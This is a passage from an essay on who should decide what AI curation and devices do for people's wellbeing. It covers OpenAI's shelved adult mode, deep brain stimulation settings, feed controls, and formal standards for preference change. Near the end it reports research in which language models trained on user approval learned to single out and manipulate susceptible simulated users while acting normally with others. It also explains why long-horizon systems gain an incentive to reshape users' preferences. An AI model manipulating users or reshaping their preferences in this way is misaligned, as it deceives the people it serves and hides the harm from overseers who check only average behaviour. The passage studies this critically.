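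In March OpenAI postponed the launch, and later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted the feature fitted the company's mission, and some investors saw little upside compared with the damage it could do to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026 the plan still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

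The council's unanimous objection did not stop the plan in January. According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive. Investors can withhold money and employees can refuse to do the work or leave, while the advisers could only try to persuade. Still, the advisers' warnings may have strengthened the other objections, especially after the press reported them. OpenAI's research plan also covers emotional attachment, a concern the advisers had raised. Since the accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, outsiders cannot tell how much the council contributed.

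The advisers more clearly affected how OpenAI carried out decisions it had already made. Individual members helped OpenAI choose which parental controls to build first and influenced the tone of its messages to families. The council also worked on a feature that lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the adult may need support, as OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

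A binding vote would have let the council keep children away from a feature meant for adults, a goal that does not depend on any particular theory of the good life. But it would also have let eight people chosen by OpenAI decide for every adult user whether attachment to a chatbot is bad for them, which does depend on such a theory. Altman's remark about moral police has some force against a veto, but not against a weaker power, such as a right to publish the council's advice or to delay a launch until the company had released the error rate of its age checks. Either power would have made the January objection harder to set aside without giving the council control over adults' choices.

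### The argument from concentrated technical authority

A broader objection, which applies even to a developer that takes good advice, is that a few companies build the leading AI systems and each chooses defaults for a very large number of people. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week by February 2026. If a bereavement counsellor has a mistaken view of grief, she misleads her own clients, and other counsellors may notice that theirs are doing better. If a developer builds the same mistake into a default, it reaches most users at once, and fewer unaffected people are left to compare them with.

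The developer also has a commercial interest in how the criteria are set. Altman reportedly suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. OpenAI has committed itself to optimising replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", and it tells its models not to push a paid plan on someone who is short of money. But the company decides which time on the site is beneficial. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports their claim that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust. A court has yet to rule on these allegations. Commercial interest can also favour caution, as it did when investors worried about OpenAI's reputation. But a company can then choose the right criteria for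 reasons unrelated to the user's good, and those reasons may change.

Finally, outsiders cannot inspect many of the criteria. OpenAI warns that its public Model Spec may not include every detail, and that users may not know what instructions OpenAI or another developer has added to a conversation. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that a system meant to promote flourishing can become paternalistic if it hides its values and presents its nudges as benevolent. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help her pursue her own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. They want many legitimate centres of oversight to prevent such imposition.

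Together these points cast doubt on a developer's legitimacy.

### What Raz and Lazar add

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority exists to serve the people under it. It is normally justified if they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. The authority should base its directives on those same reasons, and people should then let a directive replace their own weighing, rather than add it as one more consideration.

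By this standard a developer can have authority over some matters but not others. If the widow asks whether she can safely combine two sleeping pills, a well-tested system's answer may be more reliable than her own judgment, and she has good reason to follow its warning. Its answer is much less likely to be reliable if she asks how long she should grieve. Raz also recognised that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding well, and this is surely true of how to mourn a partner. A developer might therefore have no authority over her photographs.

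Raz's account also applies to the developer's motives. One of OpenAI's stated aims for the Model Spec is to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. That is a sensible aim for a company, but not a reason that applies to the widow. A rule adopted for that reason might still help her, much as a hospital's fear of lawsuits can make it more careful. She would need evidence that it does, and Raz added in a 2006 essay that people must be able to find out whether an authority is legitimate. That is difficult when the criteria are hidden and the error rates are unpublished.

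Raz's account fits a system that gives advice or refuses a request better than one that edits what a person perceives, because a filter that hides the coat gives the widow no directive to accept or reject. The philosopher Seth Lazar addresses this kind of power more directly in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, from his 2023 Tanner Lectures at Stanford. He argues that companies whose algorithms stand between people govern how those people relate to one another. They can do so in advance, by making some actions possible and others impossible, whereas a law usually leaves people able to disobey. Lazar holds that such power needs justification for how it is exercised and who exercises it as well as what it is used for, so a good purpose is not enough.

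The adult-content case shows why the three can diverge. People who wanted the feature and people who think OpenAI was right to shelve it can both object that the chief executive announced the feature without warning his staff and that the advisers' objections became public only through the press. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar argues that people subject to such power need explanations so that they can judge whether those who exercise it do so legitimately. An accurate account of how the model produced a reply would not be enough if it left out who chose the rules and why.

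Newspaper editors and film directors also shape what people see without being elected, but their readers and viewers know they are looking at someone's selection and can easily find another. Lazar's demands become more pressing as the selection becomes harder to notice or avoid, so they apply more strongly to the widow's glasses than to a playlist.

### Defaults, expertise and switching

Developers reply that someone has to set the defaults, and they are right, because shipping a filter switched off is also a choice. OpenAI adds that working out every answer from general principles during a conversation would be impractical and would make its models less predictable. These points justify having defaults, but not keeping them secret or making them hard to change. The manufacturer of the glasses could ask the widow before the filter first runs, or switch it off after a month unless she renews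 it. Either default would let her decide how long to hide the coat.

Developers also know their systems best. OpenAI's engineers found that training on sexual material produced illegal scenarios, which an outside committee might have missed. This is a strong reason to give developers the lead on what a system can do and where it fails, but a weak reason to let them decide what is good for people. OpenAI itself maintains that intelligence alone does not settle questions of value, and it consults more than 260 mental health experts because its engineers lack that knowledge. Developers also know more partly because they keep information to themselves. If OpenAI published its age-prediction errors, others could judge the risk to children nearly as well as it can.

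The last reply is that dissatisfied users can switch. This does protect someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails, since competing services are a few clicks away and their makers write different rules. It protects users less when a service remembers years of their conversations, or when they are attached to it. They also cannot leave over a rule they don't know about. And competition rewards companies for what brings users back, which may not be what is good for them, as the trial of flattering chatbots suggests.

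Being able to switch would do little to protect the widow if her glasses hid the evidence she needed to judge them, and even less if one company ran the computers for an entire simulated world. A developer that relies on the reply that users can switch therefore has to make switching easy. It could, for example, let her take her data to a competitor and have the glasses occasionally show her what they have been hiding.

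## When a clinician sets the level of happiness

Deep brain stimulation can change a patient's mood without going through the senses, so the doctor may have to decide how happy the patient should be. Unlike a developer, who chooses defaults for users they never meet, the doctor chooses a level for one patient, in the same room, and can ask how each setting feels.

### How the treatment works

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places one or more thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them by wires under the skin to a pulse generator, usually below the collarbone. The generator sends electrical pulses to the tissue around the electrodes. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic explain in *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) that doctors can adjust or reverse the stimulation, unlike older operations that destroyed tissue, though the surgery can still cause infection or bleeding. The US regulator approved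 the treatment for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease in 2002. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is the only psychiatric condition for which it has US approval, under an exemption that requires less proof that a device works.

The effect of stimulation depends on its position as well as its strength. In 2003 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on a severely depressed woman in Toronto. Applying 9 volts at the lowest contact on the electrode did nothing, but 6 volts half a millimetre higher gave her a sudden feeling of great calm, which vanished when they switched the current off.

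Patients can usually turn the device on and off at home, but the clinic controls the voltage and the other settings.

### A request to be "a little happier"

"How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 paper by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues, concerns a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and generalised anxiety. His symptoms had eased after surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, a Nautilus excerpt from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes his visit to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man to rate his wellbeing, anxiety and inner tension at each, on a scale from 1 to 10.

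| Setting | Wellbeing | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also make the $5,000 battery last longer. The next day, before going home, the man said he felt fine but asked for a higher voltage because he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The man gave in and promised to return for check-ups, but soon stopped coming.

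Three possible criteria lead to three different settings. If the aim is the highest reported happiness, the setting is 4 volts, which also removed the man's anxiety. If the aim is a mood in the normal range, it is 3 volts. If his own request decides, it is somewhere above 3 volts, though he named no figure. Better measurement would not remove the disagreement, because people could accept the same ratings and still disagree about which criterion to use.

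The highest rating is the least convincing of the three, since it came from a few minutes in a clinic and nobody knew how 4 volts would feel after a month. A person can also report a very good mood while behaving in ways they would not want. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2024 case report, describes a man whose doctors tested several stimulation settings. At his usual setting he scored 51 on a questionnaire where lower numbers mean a better mood. When they switched on one more electrode contact, his score fell to −4 and he felt ecstatic, but he also paced the room, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. A system that chose the setting with the best mood score would have kept that one.

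Clinicians mostly aim to keep mood within the normal range. *Deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant obsessive compulsive disorder*, a 2023 study of ten patients, reports that two developed hypomania (a milder form of mania) and became overexcited, talkative and euphoric while doctors were adjusting their settings. The doctors reduced or stopped the stimulation within hours. Patients may judge such episodes differently. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Patients*, 7 of 18 people recalled hypomanic phases that lasted about two days after a change of settings. Most had enjoyed them and wished they had lasted longer, although two found their energy and high spirits a bit "too much".

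The Tübingen patient made his request at 3 volts, in the state his doctor had accepted as normal, and after a night to think about it. A doctor would have less reason to discount it than a request made during euphoria. The patient had also experienced the higher settings, so he knew something about what he was asking for.

### The refusal and the pacemaker

Synofzik told the man that permanent rapture might be unhealthy. A person's moods should have room to rise and fall, and good events should still feel good. This claim about wellbeing is a plausible objection to living at 10 out of 10, but a weaker objection to being "a little happier", because someone whose average mood rises slightly may still enjoy good news and be upset by bad. Only a trial at, say, 3.3 volts could have shown whether this man would still react that way.

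The paper also considers the wider use of stimulation to make people happier and finds nothing wrong with that in itself. Its objections are that nobody had shown a benefit, that the treatment could cause severe harm, and that it was expensive, at about $20,000 for the system and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. The cost is a good reason not to operate on a healthy person, but this man already had the implant. For him, a higher setting would mainly have worn out the battery sooner, so he would have needed the minor operation to replace it earlier.

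They also argued, more modestly, that doctors have no professional duty to go beyond established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it. A doctor can decline for this reason without claiming to know what is good for the patient, much as a surgeon can decline to do a facelift. But only a clinic could change the voltage, so the doctor's refusal also determined how the man would feel for as long as he stayed with that doctor. He could otherwise only switch the device off or find someone else to adjust it.

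Synofzik and his colleagues added that patients "don't decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker". Frank objects that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. The comparison holds for how to reach a goal, but not for which goal to choose. A cardiologist and her patient both want a heart that pumps enough blood, and the cardiologist knows better how to achieve that. Synofzik knew better than his patient which settings risked mania, but the two disagreed about how happy the patient should be, and training in neurology does not settle that. On Raz's account of authority, the man had good reason to defer to his doctor on the danger of 5 volts, but much less reason to defer on whether an ordinary mood was enough.

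Frank's objection also has limits. People know how they feel now, but they are less reliable at predicting how they will feel in six months, and stimulation can alter the judgement they rely on.

### Treatment and enhancement

The appeal to "therapeutic levels" depends on a distinction between treatment, which cures an illness or relieves its symptoms, and enhancement, which improves a person beyond what good health requires. The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys applied this distinction strictly in a case he described to a Dutch newspaper in 2007. His team had operated on a young woman with OCD. At one setting of her device, her compulsions were no better, but she suddenly felt very happy and asked him to leave it there. He replied that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and turned the device off.

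Whether her happiness counted as treatment depends on the definition of health. If health is normal functioning, as the philosopher Christopher Boorse holds, she was no healthier, because she still had her compulsions. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt defines health as the ability to achieve one's vital goals, and happiness could be one of hers. The World Health Organization defines it as complete physical, mental and social wellbeing, so almost any lasting improvement in mood would be a gain in health.

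Calling something enhancement doesn't show that doctors should refuse it, either. They perform cosmetic surgery and prescribe beta blockers for stage fright. Denys could argue instead that specialist time is scarce, or that doctors aren't trained in how people should live. But without that training, they are also poorly qualified to tell a patient that her happiness is worth little.

Hedonism favours leaving the device on, provided the good feeling lasts and does not lead to worse feelings later. On the philosopher Wayne Sumner's account, a person is doing well if she is satisfied with her life, knows its real conditions and judges it by her own values. Denys's patient might have met that standard. If she understood that the compulsions remained and that the current was causing her mood, and still thought her life was better with the device on, switching it off took away her relief and left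 her with the disorder. The current could have distorted her judgement, but her doctors could have asked her again with the device off. Denys had a stronger justification for switching it off if there were other settings left to try, since one of them might have relieved the compulsions too.

Doctors can disagree about where treatment ends even when the diagnosis is clear. Mayberg regards depression as an active pain that treatment should remove. She told Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0", after which their lives are their own responsibility. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist and one of Synofzik's co-authors, thinks the core of depression is the inability to feel pleasure, so he sees restoring pleasure as treating the illness. Mayberg considers it naive to stimulate the reward system for that purpose. A depressed patient's target could therefore depend on which of them treated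 her.

### When patients hold the dial

The best-known argument against letting patients choose their own level comes from the case of a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain. Her doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and given her a control to turn on the stimulation and adjust its strength. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reported that the stimulation caused erotic sensations and that she began to use it compulsively.

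Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length. At worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, tampered with the device to get more current, and continued despite a disturbed heart rhythm. Later she had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. She sometimes begged someone to limit her access, then demanded it back soon afterwards.

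The case is evidence against treating a person's latest request as proof of what is good for her, since she made opposite requests and either could be called her own choice. It is not evidence for a doctor's view of happiness, because she too said her life had gone badly. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case established the "potential for addiction", and a single case can't establish more than that. Restricting patients to an on-off switch may not remove that potential. Mind Hacks also describes a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the "morphine like" sensation of switching his device on and off.

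Mayberg expects stimulation of the reward system to produce people who demand more and more current. Schläpfer replies that he has never seen hypomania in patients stimulated in the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway in that system, and that too much current there feels at worst like too much coffee. The man in Tübingen had made one modest request, so his case supports neither of them. A clinician could also set a safe range and let the patient adjust the voltage within it, so the man could have gone above 3 volts without reaching 5.

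Many patients do not seem to want control over their stimulation settings. In *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery to six months after it. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much control they wanted over the settings and how much they felt they had over their lives. Their desire to control the device fell while their sense of control over their lives rose, although the researchers had expected both to rise. The two changes were only weakly correlated (−0.31), and neither was linked to the improvement in movement.

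Among the 39 people with complete sets of interviews, the share who gave reasons for wanting no control over the settings rose from 54% before surgery to 77% at six months. The share who gave reasons for wanting primary control fell from 49% to 31%. Some people gave both kinds of reasons, so the groups overlap. Reasons for wanting no control included trusting the team's expertise, feeling unqualified, and being satisfied with how the device was working.

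Parkinson's patients and their doctors usually agree on the goal, which makes it easier for patients to hand over control of the settings. An earlier study by Klein and colleagues, which Merner and colleagues summarise, is more relevant to mood. Klein and colleagues held focus groups with eight people and interviewed seven, all with implants for depression or OCD. Most did not want sole or primary control and preferred that the clinical team have control. Because the sample is small and these patients had clinicians who knew them and asked how they felt at each visit, their answers are weak evidence that people would let a company make the same decision.

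### Implants that adjust themselves

Conventional stimulation runs at fixed settings until a clinician changes them. Adaptive, or closed-loop, stimulation measures brain activity and adjusts the current in response. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review from August 2026, explains that systems for Parkinson's disease mostly follow a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second, which rises and falls with the patient's difficulty in moving. Doctors can check that signal against how they see the patient move.

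Mood is harder because, according to *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression* (2025), the signals that mark a depressed state can differ greatly between people, so researchers look for each patient's own signal. UCSF's *Personalized closed loop DBS for severe treatment resistant major depression* outlines one method. Researchers first place temporary electrodes in several brain areas to find a signal that tracks the person's symptoms and a site where stimulation relieves them. A permanent device then compares the signal with a reference and stimulates when the difference reaches a threshold.

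This is still research. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a trial that compares signal-triggered stimulation with stimulation on a fixed schedule. Patients are not told which they are getting. The trial was under way in December 2025, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. *Next-Generation Neuromodulation for Anxiety*, a review from July 2026, mentions a trial that maps brain circuits for OCD in a similar way.

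Even conventional stimulation has a mixed record in depression. Neuroscience News reports that 13 of 26 patients improved in a trial led by researchers in the UK and China, and nine of them recovered almost completely. But patients and doctors knew the device was on, so expectation may explain some of the benefit. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (2026) describes two large controlled trials that stopped early because active stimulation did no better than the comparison. In May 2026, *The neuroanatomy and connectivity of the ventral striatum and ventral capsule area* still found no consistent benefit across randomised trials. For the adaptive version in depression, it cited a report on one patient.

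Even if adaptive devices work, someone has to choose the threshold, which determines how bad a person must feel before the current comes on. Synofzik made his decision once, in conversation, whereas a threshold applies such a decision many times a day, often without the patient noticing. Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all working on adaptive devices, for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020). One asked, "what are we defining as our set point?" The researcher said that normal means no tremor when the symptom is tremor, but that mood and anxiety have no such obvious zero. Another imagined a device that wrongly classified a patient's happiness at a family wedding as hypomania and reduced the stimulation, so that the symptoms returned during the party.

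In the same interviews, 57% of the researchers raised patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. That figure includes some who were not very worried, because patients trust their clinicians or can switch back to fixed stimulation. Several wanted to restrict patients' control when the electrode is in the reward system, while others wanted to restrict clinicians' access. One suggested that the device could alert the patient before it changed the current and let her override the change.

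### Grief without a diagnosis

The widow's glasses would raise the same set-point problem. A pulse or mood score that signals relapse in a depressed patient might reflect only an ordinary evening of grief in her. In Tübingen, the doctor and patient chose not to use the setting that scored highest in a few minutes of testing. Glasses built to maximise her mood score would pick the highest-scoring setting, with no doctor to question the choice. Setting a safe range and letting her adjust the filter within it would work as well as doing the same with a patient's voltage.

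The clinician's justification applies much less well to the widow. Synofzik's patient had a diagnosis, which gave his doctor an aim and a way to tell whether the treatment was working. Two months after a death, the widow may have no disorder, so relieving symptoms cannot be the aim. Synofzik also had a professional duty to act in his patient's interest, explain his refusal and offer follow-up. The glasses company may owe her little beyond a working product, and a psychiatrist on its expert council would be advising the company, not treating her.

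A clinician can also try to restore a baseline, such as the mood a patient had before falling ill. For the widow, the obvious baseline is how she felt while her partner was alive, and she may not want to feel that way yet. Many other uses of curation, such as entertainment, have no earlier state to restore.

Some of the reasons for medical caution largely disappear with glasses. They need no surgery and cost far less than an implant, and she can take them off. The 2012 paper's remaining case against making people happier rests mainly on the lack of evidence that it does them good. The company could collect that evidence, but it would first have to decide what counts as doing her good.

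## When each person sets their own criteria

The widow could decide for herself what counts as doing her good. She knows things about her grief that the manufacturer and her doctor could not easily find out, and it is her life. These are separate arguments, and the philosopher John Stuart Mill made both in *On Liberty* (1859).

### Mill's two arguments

Mill argued that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. When society interferes, it has to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong, or right in general but wrong for a particular person. The widow knows that the wedding song makes her cry and that she feels better afterwards, whereas the manufacturer knows, at best, how most bereaved customers react to songs.

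AI weakens this argument because Mill compared people with their neighbours and governments, not with a device that records a pulse all night. The glasses might predict better than she can how looking at photographs before bed will affect her sleep, but that prediction would not settle whether the photographs were worth a bad night.

Mill's other argument holds even if she is wrong. He wrote that a person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself. Others may advise an adult or plead with her, but they may not force her for her own good. If the filter prolongs her grief, she had the right to make that mistake. Better prediction could not defeat this argument, but the argument assumes that the choice is hers, which becomes doubtful if the glasses have shaped what she wants.

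### Four ways to instruct a system

A system can learn from a person's behaviour, ratings, settings or written goals. Behaviour takes no effort to supply, but *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for designing feeds, points out that behavioural signals may not match what someone deliberately wants. If the widow stares at a photograph of her partner, she may want to see more like it or may be unable to look away. Some people also change their behaviour to steer the system, for instance by rewatching a video to signal interest.

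A rating usually applies to a single item. When the widow presses "not interested" on a wedding video, she could mean she doesn't want to see that couple, any weddings, or any weddings this month.

Settings let people express a general preference, but only in terms the designer has provided. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed by values they select. They narrowed 145 values from six published lists to 78, partly by removing those that software could not identify in a single post, such as diversity of content. A user can therefore ask for more compassionate posts but not for a more varied feed. Still, in an experiment with 257 people, those who had all 78 values could say what they wanted more precisely than those who had values from only one source.

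Written goals allow for reasons and exceptions. The widow could tell her glasses to hide her late husband's belongings until the end of the month, except when his mother visits. In *Bonsai* (2025), 15 people spent several weeks using feeds they had described in their own words. They were relieved not to have to "teach" an algorithm through their behaviour, but saying what they wanted took effort. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) suggests that describing a feed could make people think about why they use social media, though nobody has yet shown that this improves their mental health or attention over time.

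People can also say how they want a system to handle their requests. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether a chatbot acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, though they acknowledge that the roles' names and descriptions could still steer that choice.

### Do the controls work, and do people use them?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos. For some, the button sent YouTube a signal such as a dislike, while for a control group it sent nothing. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. A dislike prevented only 12%, and "not interested" 11%. YouTube replied that its controls do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because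 that could create echo chambers. YouTube's view of what is good for viewers is reasonable, but it limited what they could choose for themselves.

Weak controls also make it hard for people to learn how a system responds to their actions. In design workshops for *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), users could not connect what they did with what their feeds then showed them, so they invented their own explanations.

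More recent experiments gave people stronger controls. For *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues asked 141 X users to complete a 57-item questionnaire on 19 basic values. They then collected roughly 270 posts at a time from each person's For You feed and made two versions of 20 posts each. One kept X's order, while the other ranked the posts by a value the person held strongly. Participants correctly identified the feed with more of that value 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were right 90% of the time for caring, but only 47% for avoiding upsetting other people.

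In a second experiment, 250 people ranked their feeds with sliders, one for each value. Those who moved one slider later recognised their own feed 73% of the time, and those who moved more than one did so 62% of the time. Among the 47 people who were free to move all 19 sliders, the resulting order of posts had almost no correlation with X's (0.06, where 1 would mean an identical order). Their slider settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average), so a platform could not assume that people want to see the values they report in a survey reflected in their feeds.

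Recognising a feed is different from benefiting from it, and each participant used the new ranking for only one session. Participants could set the criteria for ranking posts, but only for posts that X's algorithm had already selected.

People also have to remember that the controls exist. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested two ways of controlling YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos. Fifteen people each used one version for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Both versions let them list what they wanted to see more of or avoid. Seven people had to open a separate page to change their list. The other eight also got short prompts in the feed, such as a question about whether a video matched an item on their list.

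The people who got prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average. The other seven made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot the tool existed. Videos of the kind people had asked for made up 49% of the feed with prompts and 20% without. Part of this difference came from software that kept correcting the feed in the background. The most practical way to make YouTube follow people's stated wishes was to fake their behaviour, so the software searched for suitable videos, then played and liked them in a hidden tab.

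Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because they had so few participants, recruited through personal contacts. They also found no significant difference in how well the two versions kept out unwanted videos. Participants mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history, and rarely for a slower pace or help with compulsive use. This may be because the prompts appeared alongside particular videos and contained questions about them.

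Other evidence suggests that people will also use controls that are easy to reach. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) counted 248 settings changes and at least 79 requests not to see something again in one trial of a recommendation system with user controls. People clicked on 65% of the system's standard recommendations and 62% of a more diverse selection. The paper concludes that users prefer personalisation by default, but click rates are weak evidence for this, because the controls exist partly to let people ask for something other than what they click on.

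Where the manufacturer puts the controls therefore matters for the widow. If the manufacturer hides the filter's settings in a menu, it can say the choice was hers, although she may never open the menu.

### When curation changes what a person wants

The main difficulty, even with good controls, is that a system's choices can change the preferences people use to judge it. Suppose a man values a quiet month at 6 and a stimulating one at 4. A system gives him stimulation, and after three months he values a quiet month at 3 and a stimulating one at 9.

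| Scores used | Quiet | Stimulation | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 4 | Quiet |
| After | 3 | 9 | Stimulation |

If the system asks him at the end whether it did well, he will sincerely say yes, though at the start he would have sincerely said no. Asking more carefully would not help, because he is not mistaken either time.

A system could cause this change without anyone intending it. Suppose it adds up the enjoyment he feels each month. Over *n* months, quiet gives him 6*n*. Stimulation gives him 4 for each of the first three months and 9 for each month after that, or 9*n* − 15 in total. The totals are equal at five months, and after that stimulation's is higher. A system that plans four months ahead would leave his preferences alone, but one that plans a year ahead would change them, because stimulation would give him 93 over the year and quiet would give him 72.

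Recent experiments show parts of this process in real feeds. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. People who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more active and more conservative in their political opinions. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The experiment measured political opinions rather than tastes, but it suggests that turning an algorithm off may not undo its influence.

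*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports on a video platform where a campaign changed at most one in 400 recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% that week and night-time use by nearly 15%, and people remained more active for several weeks. The recommender had adapted to their behaviour, so the lasting effect may reflect a change in the system more than a change in what people wanted, and behavioural data alone cannot separate the two.

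### Eight standards for changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) described the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model, a Markov decision process, has a reward function *R* that never changes. A system in state *s* takes action *a*, reaches state *s′* and gets a reward *R(s, a, s′)*. It looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

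Carroll and colleagues add a variable, *θ*, for everything in a person's mind that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes *R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′)*, and an action can change *θ* as well as *s*. The same month of stimulation can therefore score 4 under one *θ* and 9 under another. They call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every *θ* the person could reach, and they define influence as any difference from how *θ* would have developed if the system had done nothing.

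They also prove a general version of the man's case, for a person with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. A system that adds up rewards as the person experiences them will have an incentive to cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it. For the man, the average is 9 after the change and at most 6 without it.

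The table compares eight standards for what such a system should maximise by applying each to the man over a year. This assumes that without the system he would have equal amounts of quiet and stimulation, and that neither this mix nor a quiet year would change his scores.

| Standard | Whose scores count | Choice for the man | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His at each moment | Stimulation | Rewards making him easier to please |
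| Final | His at the end, for the whole year | Stimulation | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial | His at the start, for the whole year | Quiet | Can lock in early mistakes |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Quiet | Gives up on helping his values improve |
| Constrained real-time | His at each moment, but the system may not influence them | Quiet | Rules out good influence, such as teaching |
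| Myopic | His now, for the next step only | Quiet | Misses later harm |
| Privileged | One set treated as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could reach; none may rate the result worse than doing nothing | The existing mix | May permit no action at all |

Four of the standards choose quiet, which may seem right, but each fails in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. Judged by his initial scores, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. The natural-shifts standard gives the same result. The myopic standard fails with clickbait, which pleases people at the next step but later leaves them disappointed with the service.

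ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability, is the most cautious standard. The man's usual mix is worth 5 a month by his early scores and 6 by his later ones. More quiet would make the year worse by the later scores, and more stimulation would make it worse by the early ones, so the system has to leave the mix as it is. Adding up real-time scores assumes that a 9 means as much after the change as before it, but he may have begun to use the scale differently. ParetoUD has the advantage of avoiding this assumption, because it compares outcomes only within each set of scores.

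The scores also don't show what kind of change took place. If the activity were playing the piano instead of stimulation, and all the scores stayed the same, most people would be glad that someone had encouraged him, even though he cares less for quiet than he did. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. Any standard that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike, so someone has to judge which changes are good.

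Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either allow objectionable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their analysis assumes that the system knows a person's preferences and how these will change, but a real system would have to estimate both. Existing methods also resemble some of the weaker standards. Recommenders that learn to maximise engagement over time come close to the real-time standard, while chatbot training based on ratings of finished replies is closer to the final one. But people manage without a theory when they help friends whose preferences are changing, so Carroll and colleagues think AI systems could learn to make acceptable trade-offs too.

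*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) later tested the worry about ratings by training language models to win approval from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate the users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. Real people may respond differently, but the result suggests that a provider that checks only average behaviour could miss the users whose judgement its system had changed.

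### Adaptive preferences

People can also come to want only what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting them without choosing to. Elster contrasted this unconscious adjustment with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, which he thought compatible with autonomy.

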